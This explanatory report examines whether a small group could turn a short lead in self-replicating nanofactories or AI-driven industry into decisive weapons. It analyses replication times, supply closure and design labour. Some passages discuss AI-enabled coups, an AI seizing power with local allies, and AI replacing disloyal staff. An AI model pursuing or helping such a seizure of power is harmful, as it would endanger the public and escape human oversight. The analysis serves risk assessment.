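# Whether Advanced AI Would Let a Small Group Turn a Short Lead into Decisive Weapons

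## The question and where it came from

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed form of production in which machines with working parts a few billionths of a metre across would build products by placing molecules under programmed control. Some writers call it atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody is known to have built such a system. Since the 1980s, writers on technology and strategy have asked what its first owner could do with it in a war. If one group obtained factories that could build more factories, and its nearest rival got them some weeks or months later, could the group use the interval to design, build and command weapons that its rivals could not counter? And could it do this with the people it has, or would it need an AI system to do the work of the engineers, planners and soldiers it lacks?

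The lead is the time between one actor reaching a capability and its nearest rival reaching it. A small group here means anything from a few people to a few hundred, inside or outside a state, acting without the consent of the wider institutions around them. Both definitions matter because most of the older writing is about states, and a conclusion about a government with a three-year lead applies poorly to sixty people with a three-week lead.

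### What the technology would be

"Nanotechnology" is a much broader term than "molecular manufacturing". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count as nanotechnology, though none of them can manufacture large objects under program control. The United States has run a multi-billion-dollar nanotechnology programme since 2001 but has nothing like a molecular factory.

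The proposal centres on the nanofactory, a machine that would make finished goods by molecular manufacturing, including the parts for more nanofactories. The engineer Eric Drexler did most to develop the idea. In the letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his best-known book, Drexler (2006) estimates that a ten-kilogram nanofactory could turn simple chemical feedstock into ten kilograms of products "in hours or less", with raw materials as the main cost. He compares it to the computer, a single machine that replaced the typewriter, the calculator and the darkroom because its tiny, fast parts can arrange bits in any pattern. A nanofactory would do the same with molecules. If each nanofactory could make all of its own parts and produce its own weight in hours, the number of nanofactories could double in hours, and this possibility drew the attention of people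 who think about war.

In 1986 Drexler described "replicating assemblers", tiny machines that would build things, including copies of themselves. By 1992, in the technical book *Nanosystems*, he had concluded that desktop-scale factories would be simpler and more efficient. Popular culture kept the older image and turned it into swarms that eat the world. The strategic question concerns the later design, a factory that has an owner and needs feedstock, power and instructions.

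Every claim about nanofactories in war depends on a machine that may never be built. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that it could not work, in an exchange with Drexler published in 2003. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the calculations in *Nanosystems* and found, in words that Drexler quotes, that the performance of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It called for experimental demonstrations. Drexler presents both episodes as steps towards vindication, but he was a party to the dispute, and the committee's sentence could just as naturally mean that nobody knew whether such systems would work.

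### Why a factory became a military question

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud worried mainly about the quantity of weapons that molecular manufacturing could produce. Better materials and smaller parts would also improve most weapons, but he dismissed most of the imagined gadgets because clever devices count for little against an enemy who is numerous, well armed and able to destroy you. He estimated that with mature molecular manufacturing, a country could build up to the limits of its raw materials and energy in as little as a day, though he expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities and feedstocks. These durations are assumptions about a machine nobody has built, but the direction of the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Arsenals have always taken years of labour and a visible share of national income to build, which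 has given rivals time to notice and respond.

Gubrud also argued that advanced artificial general intelligence could lead to much the same dilemmas even if molecular assemblers proved unworkable. He defined it as systems that could serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military work where a human brain would otherwise be necessary, from running a mine to planning a battle. He wrote that people, rather than materials or technology, set the scale of industrial production and military operations, so replacing them would remove that limit. His reason for expecting similar dilemmas was that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating.

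That gives a test for what counts as a "similar" technology, which is any production or weapons system whose output is limited more by design and command than by labour. An ordinary missile plant fails the test because it needs skilled workers and its missiles need crews. A fully automated plant making machines that need no operators would pass. The word "potentially" is an important qualification, because an automated plant that cannot make its own computer chips still depends on whoever does, and Gubrud himself expected conventional automated industry to copy itself much more slowly than nanotechology would. Still, the test does not require nanotechnology, so the question remains relevant for readers who think Smalley was right.

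### A short history

Drexler raised the military problem in the first edition of *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he feared that the first state to build assemblers could quickly create a decisive force. In *Policy and Prospects*, the Foresight Institute, which grew up around his ideas, warned that the devastation could at worst be as thorough as a nuclear war's. Gubrud's 1997 paper then added that AI, like assemblers, could lead to the same instability.

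People also disagreed about how the order in which the two technologies arrived would matter. On a mailing list in January 1999, a contributor named Billy Brown suggested that automated engineering would lead to disaster if it came well before nanotechnology, but to a very fast technological takeoff if the two developed together. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, answered that he would swap the outcomes. Primitive nanotechnology would bring "wars fought with half-baked weapons", while a mature version arriving all at once would let the winner take over without much trouble. He expected nanotechnology to start out primitive. His two cases differ in whether somebody can supply finished designs when the factories appear, which is already most of the question this report considers.

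In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as a book, with contributions from colleagues. In it, an essay by Yudkowsky on nanotechnology comes directly before Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky" and "Total Tech Wars". A writer on Econlib who sided with Hanson summarized their shared view that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in many places, with no dramatic advantage for whoever moved first.

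Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage". Later discussion of the idea turned towards policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast a race between the United States and China for control of advanced AI. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" where Bostrom would have used his term.

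Since 2025 the subject has returned in work on AI and power, including studies of how AI might help a few people stage a coup. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening essay of a series, lists eight routes by which an actor with superior AI might dominate. Nanotechnology is seventh, after cyberweapons and just before "unknown unknowns". It is now treated as one of the things AI might deliver, a reversal from 1986, when the assembler was the goal and machine intelligence was one possible means of reaching it.

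### What would count as decisive

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient to "achieve complete world domination". A weapon that only wins a battle, or a war against one neighbour, does not meet this definition. Pimpale's narrower definition requires the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. He includes will because an option its owner would never take, even in retaliation, hardly confers an advantage. The same weapon might therefore be decisive for a terrorist group and useless to a democracy.

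Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes a sceptical argument about size from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everybody else put together. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity, equivalent to ten trillion dollars' worth of effort, to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader replied that the team would need to outproduce only the armed forces that matter, not the whole economy. Christiano answered that a thousandfold rise would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a large enough jump was conceivable but unlikely.

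A self-copying factory is one of the few proposed ways to get a jump of that size, which is why nanotechnology often comes up in arguments about AI. But the jump would be in the output of goods. Christiano's comparison also covers research, and a factory doesn't directly add to the number of people thinking. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), writing for the research group AI Impacts, described and disputed the same sceptical view, in which growth is continuous and spread over many projects, and coalitions form against any front-runner.

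Both camps cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas, as they did in the discussion under Grace's guide. Some argued that a few hundred men twice brought down an empire, so a small group with better technology can win. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from epidemics and from local rebels who far outnumbered them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI seizing power could find local allies too. Perhaps it could, but Cortés and Pizarro won largely by getting other people to fight, so their conquests are weak evidence for what a small group can do with only what it produces itself.

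### Who the small group might be

Outsiders without a state or large firm behind them have the hardest start. Gubrud thought it foolish to expect a small team to develop molecular manufacturing in the near term, and estimated that a serious effort would cost billions of dollars. Outsiders would more likely have to steal the capability or acquire it late, after open research had nearly completed it. In Grace's summary, Bostrom allows that a small AI team might add the last pieces to a large public stock of insights, and notes that authorities would struggle to trace a small project that hid from the beginning. But Pimpale observes that a hidden capability loses its value once others learn of it, so its owner has to use it rather than just threaten to.

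A company's leaders start with money, staff and legal possession of the technology, but they also operate on some government's territory. Bostrom expected governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming to monitor the leading projects or take them over. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start seizing everyone else's. The first rival such a group has to worry about may be its own government, which can send police without any advanced weapons.

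A faction inside a state could inherit test ranges, trained forces and a working deterrent, but it would have trouble getting its colleagues to go along. One reader of Grace's guide suggested that the United States could have used its brief monopoly of the atomic bomb to dominate the world. Grace thought this plausible for the country, but added that it would have been hard for any small group involved. Scientists, aircrews and officials would all have had to cooperate. Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group that does the work from the size of the group that controls it, and he lists AI solutions to problems of loyalty among the things that could widen a leading project's advantage. If machines did the work and obeyed only the faction, a tiny group could control an enormous workforce.

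### Comparing the times

For any of these groups the matter comes down to whether it can finish before its rivals catch up:

design time + testing time + production time + deployment time < lead

Design is the time from having the factory to having a complete plan for a weapon. Testing establishes that the weapon works. Production makes enough of them, and deployment puts them in place under someone's command. The inequality is this report's own simplification, not a formula from the literature. Its stages can overlap, since a group can test one part while it designs another. Design can also begin before the factory exists, which is called design-ahead, and each day of design done early subtracts a day from the left-hand side.

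In a hypothetical case, a group has a lead of sixty days and needs five to produce an arsenal and fifteen to deploy it, which leaves forty for design and testing. A factory ten times faster would cut production to half a day, saving four and a half days. Halving the time for design and testing would save twenty. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008 about a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating factories, where one group succeeds a week before the others. He argued that having the factories first would not mean having weapons first, unless somebody had already published debugged designs.

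The condition is deliberately strict. A rival that obtains the factory on day sixty still has to design and build something with it, so a leader that needs longer than its lead to build weapons may well still arm first. But the rival's own factories will then be running, which makes it much harder to argue that the leader would have a weapon the rival cannot counter. The inequality also leaves out everything a rival can do with what it already has, including nuclear missiles.

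In Bostrom's historical cases, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. Gubrud thought a determined country could lead by a few years at most, because being early is expensive and being slightly later is far cheaper. Pimpale expects systems descended from today's language models to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, with several projects advancing at once and none far ahead. On that view, AI that speeds up design for the leader will soon do the same for its rivals, so the lead will shrink as design takes less time.

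## What a head start is worth when factories copy themselves

Self-copying factories would change the production time more than the other three times on the left-hand side of that inequality. The size of the change depends on the replication time, which is how long a factory takes to make one complete copy of itself.

Call the replication time T and the lead L. The leader gets its first factory on day zero and sets every factory it owns to making more, so after t days it has 2^(t/T) of them. The rival gets an identical factory L days later, does the same, and has 2^((t−L)/T). Dividing the first number by the second makes t drop out:

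leader's factories ÷ rival's factories = 2^(L/T)

If two sides start with the same number of factories and each factory copies itself in time T, a side that starts earlier by L will have 2^(L/T) times as many factories as the other for as long as both keep doubling. With a lead of one week, that ratio is 128 to 1 if factories copy themselves daily, but only about 1.01 to 1 if they do so yearly. A ten-to-one advantage takes a lead of about 3.3 replication times, which is 3.3 days with daily copying and 3.3 years with yearly copying.

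Even a 128-to-1 lead can be small in absolute terms. If each machine is like Drexler's ten-kilogram nanofactory and makes its own weight in goods each day, 128 of them produce 1.28 tonnes a day. The rival has one such machine and whatever armed forces it already had.

The formula also assumes that both sides start with one factory and copy at the same speed. If factories take 24 hours to copy themselves, a state that starts a week late but with 128 factories catches up on its first day. A rival with faster machines eventually overcomes any lead. If its factories take 18 hours to copy themselves and the leader's take 24, it closes a one-week gap 28 days after the leader began.

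In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud supposed that mature replicators might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. The replicators would multiply, then build a second layer of machinery to make the weapons, with each stage taking minutes to hours. Each generation of delay would roughly double a country's disadvantage in force levels, so at fifteen minutes per generation, a country that started an hour late would be behind by 16 to 1.

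At that speed, a buildup could reach Gubrud's limits of matter and energy within hours, and the formula would then stop applying. A one-kilogram replicator doubling every fifteen minutes would outweigh the Earth in under twenty-one hours. Once the leader reaches its limit, the rival keeps doubling, so in the one-day case the ratio drops from 128 to 64 after a day, and after a week the two are level if they have equal resources. A very short replication time therefore gives the leader a period about as long as its lead when it has built everything it can and the rival has built little. Shortening the replication time further barely lengthens that period.

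Gubrud was thinking of countries with mines, power grids and territory. A small group would reach its limit much sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that each kilogram of product takes 100 megajoules, about the energy in three litres of petrol. A site with a one-megawatt power connection could then make at most 864 kilograms a day, however many factories it held. Starting from one ten-kilogram machine, a stock of machines that doubled daily would reach that limit before its seventh doubling. To grow further, the group would need more power and land, which outsiders would notice more easily than a machine on a desk.

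Yudkowsky cited a more dramatic figure for replicators that feed on their surroundings, a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some kinds could spread through the Earth in two days. This is best treated as an outer limit. Machines that copy themselves in the open would be much harder to build than a factory with a supply of feedstock. They would also have to travel to keep multiplying, because only the copies at the edge of a crowd would still have material to use. Covering the planet with replicators would not in itself give anyone weapons they could control.

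### The last missing part

All of this assumes that a factory makes every one of its own parts. A production system's closure is the share of its parts that it can make without outside supply, and closure slightly below 100% can change the result completely.

Suppose a factory can make 99% of a copy of itself in a day, but its owner has to buy one computer chip for each copy and can get only ten chips a day. For the first five days there are enough chips, and the number of factories doubles daily. Then the spare chips run out, and the owner gains only ten factories a day, however many it already has. After a week it has 71 factories, compared with 128 if chips were unlimited. After thirty days it has 301 instead of about a billion.

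The lead also loses its value. A rival that starts a week later with the same supply of chips has 231 factories on day thirty. The leader then has about 1.3 times as many, and that ratio shrinks every day afterward. A group could stockpile chips beforehand, but it would have to buy them from someone else before it had any advantage. A thousand chips would cover about ten doublings, and a million about twenty.

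The percentage of its own parts that a factory makes is, on its own, a poor guide to how fast it can copy itself. A factory that makes half its parts and buys the rest, all ordinary steel, may well multiply faster than one that makes 99% of its parts but has to wait for a rare component.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the parts in a humanoid robot with the world's output of each part. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year but only about three million planetary reducers, which are precision gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force. Each robot needs six, so even if every reducer went into a humanoid, production would be capped at roughly 500,000 a year. Output in 2025 was around 16,000, so the cap does not yet limit production. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand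 could raise reducer production ten- to thirtyfold by 2030, because making reducers does not require clean rooms. Building that supplier capacity would still take years, far longer than a lead of weeks.

Yudkowsky used partial closure to argue against a sudden monopoly. He imagined twenty-five countries racing, sharing some results and withholding others. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from materials around them, many others would have machines that copied themselves from prepared feedstock. When the leader reached the earlier feedstock stage, others would already have produced some machines on assembly lines. No country would suddenly be the only one with self-replication, and all of them would still have their old arsenals. He added that this was a story with many details, any of which could go wrong.

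Gradual progress is a better argument against a small group gaining a sudden, decisive lead than against a leading country doing so. Closure can rise gradually from 90% to 99% to 100% while growth jumps at the end. In the chip example, the last 1% is the difference between 301 factories and a billion. If factories double daily, a country that reaches full closure a week before an equal rival still gains a 128 to 1 advantage. But a small group probably starts with one factory. If a rival state already has 10,000 nearly complete machines from its assembly lines, the group needs more than thirteen doublings to match that number, and a week's lead gives it only seven. The argument also depends on results leaking or being for sale. If one project worked in secret and everyone else had stalled at 50%, it could still gain a sudden lead.

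### Leaving the world economy

Hanson's broader objection, in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), is that futurists habitually imagine machines and communities that depend far less on the rest of the world than anything in a modern economy does. He suspected that this habit came from our evolutionary past in small, largely self-sufficient tribes. People became rich by specialising and trading, first within towns, then between regions and now across the world, and regions that were isolated from each other grew more slowly. On this view, a group that withdrew from the world economy with its factory would give up the main thing that makes everyone else productive.

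He also thought people overestimated how much the factory would save. Manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in it for about 5%. Control over atoms would directly make only that capital cheaper, so even if the capital became free, the saving would be about 5% if nothing else changed. Building what he called "genie" nanotechnology, a single device that makes anything from a design, would also require automating quality control, waste management and error recovery. That would take far more advanced AI than existed when he wrote.

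In the mailing-list post *Social Implications of Nanotech*, Hanson (2003) added that a general-purpose fabricator would have to compete with specialised machines, which might be faster, waste less material or make better products. If a self-copying fabricator cost much more to design than an ordinary one, ordinary ones might be plentiful before the first self-copying one appeared. That would shrink the advantage of whoever built it, since rivals would already be making similar goods cheaply.

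In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson wrote that a plant that could copy itself in much less than a year could give the first power to have one a large, sudden and destabilising cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on what production cost just before. How suddenly it arrived would depend on the replication time, the lead and whether designs for useful products were available.

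Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that nanotechnology might escape the dependence Hanson described because it could do without outside suppliers. Someone writing better software still needed Intel for chips and a power company for electricity, and could improve neither. A molecular factory could take its raw material from its surroundings, where every atom is in effect a perfectly made spare part, and build solar cells for power. The more of these steps a group did for itself, the more each improvement would help with the next. He imagined a modern computer sent back to 1950. Even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because the computing industry depends on chip factories, but the owner of a future nanofactory with a library of finished designs might be able to.

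Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how small a closed system can be. Living cells, which Hanson himself described as largely autonomous manufacturing plants, are tiny and nearly closed, so such a system is physically possible. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could be that small and closed while also making missiles or aircraft to order. Yudkowsky thought biology was misleading here, because evolution builds self-copying into everything it produces, whether or not it is easy.

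Hanson's cost shares seem weaker as evidence about war than about living standards. They describe an economy that makes everything people want, at prices that include wages, whereas a group planning an attack needs large numbers of a few kinds of machine and doesn't need to be rich. His point about automation is also weaker now, because AI looks much closer than it did in 1999. But Yudkowsky's reply works only for a mature system, and the early system is what matters for a group with a short lead. An early system would need the special feedstocks Gubrud expected, so its owner would still be buying from the economy it hoped to dominate.

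### How fast robot factories could multiply

Nobody can measure a nanofactory, but there are statistics on ordinary industry. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought, considers what would happen to physical production once AI and robots could do the work of people. It estimates how long a dollar's worth of physical capital takes to produce a dollar's worth of new value, whether from mining or manufacturing, and finds a doubling time of about a year.

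They also treated the doubling times of living things as a limit on how fast machines might multiply. One reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator, so machines might multiply faster than anything in biology. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill, covers the case for doubling times as short as a week. It divides the process into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without them, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. The one-week figure is therefore not a forecast for the first robot factories.

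The most detailed estimates come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder assumed AI that can do any work a person can at a competitive cost, which he says current systems are not close to doing. He started with the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and added the robots and computers needed to replace the workers. He calculated that the whole system could double roughly every year, at its fastest, if it reinvested all its output and used no new technology. If it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

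The underlying calculation, in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), holds up fairly well under more pessimistic assumptions. If robots and computing cost ten times his central estimate, the doubling time is just over two years at today's rate of factory use. Mining poorer ores slows growth only a little. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the reserves, and switching to solar or nuclear power would push the doubling time towards two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. If the capital in an essential sector takes a long time to produce enough to replace itself, that sector limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

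Readers of the first part argued about chips, which pose the closure problem on the scale of a country. One reader thought that doubling the production of advanced semiconductors every year might be too hard at any level of spending, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required and that a larger chip sector could compensate for long lead times, but he conceded that he had not looked at the question in detail. The reader suspected that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling if not at the first, and neither of them had the data to settle it.

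In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder let production methods change. An economy without human workers needs no offices or driver's cabs, and one that doubles every year gains little from building machines to last thirty years. Choosing methods to suit these conditions, including some from as far back as 1947 that used less machinery, cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

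Construction time makes it hard to go much lower. In Binder's simplest model the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

where a is the rate at which capital would reproduce itself with no delay and τ is the time a new plant takes to build. Suppose a is 2 per year. With no delay, output would double every 4.2 months, and with a six-month construction time it doubles every 7.3 months. If the plants become ten times as productive, the doubling time without delay falls below two weeks, but with the six-month delay it falls only to 2.4 months. Denain and Rivière put the time to build a robot factory at six to nine months in China, when money is no object, and at two years or more in most Western countries. A nanofactory that built its successor on the next bench would avoid most of this delay, which is a large part of why it is so much more alarming on paper.

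Smaller equipment might also shorten the doubling time. An engineer commenting on Binder's third part had worked out a plan for a self-copying machine shop. He argued that most industrial processes run about N times faster when the equipment is N times smaller, though exceptions include ovens and electric motors. He chose one-fifth scale and calculated a doubling time of about five weeks. The products would weigh 1/125 as much, so the small shop would eventually have to build a full-sized one. He described his analysis as crude, and nobody has built the shop.

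For single products, Binder's rates have rough precedents in past mobilisations. In the figures that Denain and Rivière collected, American fighter production in the Second World War grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. But part of that growth came from converting car factories, and each factory could be converted only once.

The table gives 2^(L/T) for these estimates. "Limits" means the leader would run out of matter, energy or space before reaching the calculated ratio.

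| Production system | Doubling time | One-week lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature replicators (Gubrud) | 15 minutes | limits | limits |
| Nanofactory in the worked example | 1 day | 128 to 1 | limits |
| Fast case discussed by Forethought | 1 week | 2 to 1 | limits |
| One-fifth-scale machine shop | 5 weeks | 1.15 to 1 | about 1,400 to 1 |
| Robot economy, revised methods (Part 3) | 4 to 8 months | 1.02–1.04 to 1 | 2.8–8 to 1 |
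| Robot economy, 2017 methods (Part 1) | 1 year | 1.01 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", which seems fair. Binder's annual rate is also a maximum for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. He expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and overall production would take several.

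The annual rate applies to a system of 402 industries, which a small group doesn't own. A company or faction with a few robot plants would have to buy gearboxes, chips and power from outsiders, so it could grow only as fast as its suppliers allowed. A government that controls a whole industrial base is much better placed. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. He thinks a state with few people but automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous state without such industry. To get the same benefit, a faction would have to keep control of the country's industry for those two years.

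## Designing the weapons without advanced AI

If a small group had a factory that copied itself every day and needed only simple feedstock from outside, it would have 128 factories after a week. It would still have no weapons, because the factories could make only what somebody had designed. In his 2008 essay on nanotechnology, Yudkowsky treated the need for designs as the main obstacle to a sudden takeover. The group would need weapons and, if it won, some way to govern, such as pervasive surveillance. Engineers would have to design all of this and get it working. He concluded that a one-week lead might be nowhere near enough.

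He compared the problem with software. Programmers control every bit in a computer, and copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so in a sense software already has its nanofactory. Yet getting the bits to do what people want still takes an international supply chain of millions of programmers. Large software projects often run late even though copying is nearly free, so free manufacturing is not enough to make design quick.

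Yudkowsky made a related criticism of Drexler's *Nanosystems*. He thought its assumptions were properly conservative everywhere he could see except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a failed component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Real failures are rarely that simple, because a worn part may work badly for weeks, or may damage another part so that the symptoms appear somewhere else.

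The difficulty grows quickly with the number of kinds of part, since n kinds can interact in n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A machine with 1,000 kinds of part has 499,500 pairs. If an engineer needed an hour to rule out trouble in each pair, the checks alone would take about 250 person-years. Good designers avoid most of this work by keeping parts from affecting each other, but they first have to know which parts might do so.

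Drexler had offered a partial answer in *Engines of Creation*. Engineers run so many experiments, he wrote, because ordinary materials are hard to predict. They can't be sure, for example, how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends. Assemblers would build to precise specifications, so designers would experiment only where it was quicker or cheaper than calculating, or where they lacked basic knowledge. That would remove one large source of surprises, but others would remain. Software has no metal fatigue, yet it still surprises programmers because its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. A weapon also has to work in different weather and terrain, against an enemy trying to make it fail.

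Weapons that cost almost nothing don't need to be very reliable, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument somewhat. If each of 1,000 missiles has an independent 20% chance of failing, about 800 will work. But a design flaw appears in every copy, so one mistake in the guidance software could make all 1,000 miss. A group that went from first design to mass production in a few days might discover the mistake only in battle. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud complained that people who imagine future weapons usually give themselves equipment that never breaks down and an enemy who doesn't adapt.

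### Ten thousand person-years

Nobody knows how much work it would take to design an arsenal for a nanofactory to build. For illustration, suppose it takes 10,000 person-years, including the control software. At $250,000 per engineer per year, that would cost $2.5 billion, which is modest for modern weapons. Developing the F-35 fighter cost the United States more than $50 billion. If 50 engineers share the work, then

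10,000 person-years ÷ 50 people = 200 years

This is a minimum because it assumes that the work divides perfectly into fifty shares, that nobody waits for a colleague's results, and that the fifty people together know everything the job requires.

The Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, shows how much labor designing a new weapon can take. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, first thought that about 50 scientists and 50 technicians could do the work. The laboratory opened in April 1943 and had more than 2,000 staff by the first test in July 1945. If staffing averaged 1,200 over those 27 months, which is only a rough guess, the work took about 2,700 person-years, or 54 years for a group of 50.

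In the earlier example of a sixty-day lead, production and deployment left forty days for design and testing. Fifty people can do about 5.5 person-years of work in that time. They would therefore have to finish 99.8% of a job the size of the one at Los Alamos before the lead began, or 99.95% of the work on the 10,000 person-year arsenal.

Some real weapons have needed far less work. In 1943 Lockheed designed and built the prototype of the P-80, an American jet fighter, in 143 days with a couple of dozen engineers, or roughly ten person-years of design. The team was designing a fairly familiar kind of machine, used a British engine and could use Lockheed's workshops. Even so, the prototype was far from ready for war. Crashes killed Lockheed's chief test pilot in October 1944 and America's leading fighter ace in August 1945, and the P-80 never fought an enemy aircraft in World War II.

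The P-80 shows that a few very good engineers can quickly design a single machine of a kind they understand well. An arsenal meant to overcome every rival would need many kinds of machine, plus the sensors, communications and software to make them work together. But modern engineers have much better tools than the staff of Los Alamos had. A writer for the Foresight Institute recalled that in the 1990s he wrote a program that designed microprocessors from a description of their instruction set. People were already starting to call such programs design automation rather than AI, he said. Tools like this would reduce the 2,700 person-years, perhaps by a lot, but fitting the work into forty days would require about a 500-fold reduction.

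The group would also have to build the factory, which Gubrud believed a small team could not do in the near term. He thought such a project could probably use as many teams of designers, experimenters and theorists as anyone could assemble, and he expected the work to become a major industry once people began racing to develop applications.

Designing the weapons early costs much more than designing them slightly later, so a small group that starts early can't pay for it. If the group waits until it can afford the work, its rivals will be close behind, and its lead will probably be too short to design much.

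### Starting before the factory exists

The obvious way to get around a short lead is to design the weapons before it begins. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler predicted that once assemblers were clearly on the way, companies and countries would begin designing things for them to build, so as not to start from nothing when assemblers arrived. With good simulation software, generous margins for error and some backup designs, engineers could design many systems that would work the first time anyone built them. Years of quiet design work might then turn into hardware very suddenly.

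His case rests on a difference between science and engineering. A scientist wants to know exactly how strong a cable is. The designer of a bridge needs to know only that

stress in the cable < stress that would break it

If the margin is wide enough, neither number has to be exact. Engineers can design with confidence for conditions they have not measured precisely, as long as they know the relevant laws. Molecular manufacturing might make wide margins easier to achieve, because its products would be much stronger for their weight.

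Drexler's historical example was Leonardo da Vinci, who proposed ball bearings about three hundred years before people could make good ones. Leonardo understood geometry and leverage, and lacked only precise enough parts. But his flying machines could never have worked, because nobody in his time understood aerodynamics. Drexler argued that molecular machines are more like the bearings, since physicists now understand the laws that govern ordinary matter.

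As with the bearings, engineers could work out some parts of a weapon years before anyone could build them. They could calculate the strength of a lighter airframe, for example. They would have much more trouble predicting how ten thousand small machines would perform together against an opponent who changed tactics. Designing in wide margins would help little there, because the engineers wouldn't know which quantities needed them.

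Los Alamos staff worked on bomb designs for about two years before the Manhattan Project's plants had made enough material for a bomb, and they were ready to test one soon after the material arrived. But in 1944, measurements on early samples showed that one of the planned designs would not work, and the laboratory had to reorganise around another. It had more than a thousand people and about a year to recover, whereas a small group that made a similar discovery on the day its factory started running might have fifty people and forty days.

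People have also disagreed about whether designing so far ahead is worthwhile. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe the objection that even a complete and correct design for an assembler would not speed up its development, because experimenters lack the tools to build it. Whatever its merits for assemblers, this objection has less force for weapons. The group wants its weapon designs ready when the factory starts working, so the designs can be useful even if they don't help anyone build the factory.

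At the time, however, nobody had designed the whole factory. Freitas and Merkle write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that *Nanosystems* argued persuasively that assemblers were feasible but gave no design for a specific one. Drexler had offered several workable solutions to each basic design problem without choosing between them. In 2006 he reported that researchers had designed and simulated some advanced molecular machines, and that people could design and make million-atom folded DNA structures in a single working day. This was progress on components, but a factory would still take much more work, and a tested weapon would take even more.

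Until the factory's capabilities are known, a weapon designer has to guess which materials it can handle, how large its products can be and what its error rate will be. A wrong guess could mean redesigning every part. People working on the leading factory project are best placed to guess correctly, which gives a faction inside the project an advantage over outsiders.

Design-ahead is still the part of the job that a small group could hide most easily, because it needs only engineers, computers and time. Fifty people working for ten years could do 500 person-years of design. That is substantial, but only 5% of the design work for the hypothetical arsenal. A defence ministry that assigned 5,000 engineers to the work could finish it all in two years.

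States could therefore use design-ahead to protect themselves against someone else's lead. Gubrud warned that "virtual" arsenals would help make a world with molecular manufacturing unstable. If the term means weapons that exist only as finished plans, a rival with such an arsenal could begin production as soon as it had a working factory. A group with a sixty-day lead would then have sixty days before it faced a well-designed arsenal, instead of sixty days plus the time its rival needed to design one.

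### Prototypes, copies and stolen plans

The factory itself might speed up design by making prototypes cheap, as Treder (2005) argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, written for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank he co-founded. With one, engineers could build a prototype, find its flaws and build a better one almost at once, then make huge numbers of the final design overnight. Treder was writing mainly about countries, but he also expected the technology to encourage rival groups within them, and feared that transnational extremists would use it for terrorism.

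How much time a faster factory would save depends on how much of each design round is spent building the prototype. Suppose a weapon needs twenty rounds, each with sixty days to build a prototype, five to test it and fifteen to find the faults and redesign it. The whole process takes 1,600 days. If the factory builds each prototype in one day, the total falls to 420 days, which is almost four times as fast but still seven times as long as a sixty-day lead.

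A group could reduce the number of rounds by building many versions at once. Drexler thought that with replicating assemblers it would be easy to run a million ordinary experiments at the same time. But somebody would have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and fifty engineers could study only a tiny fraction of them. Programmers, similarly, can often build and run a new version of a program within minutes, but they still spend much of their time finding out why it doesn't work.

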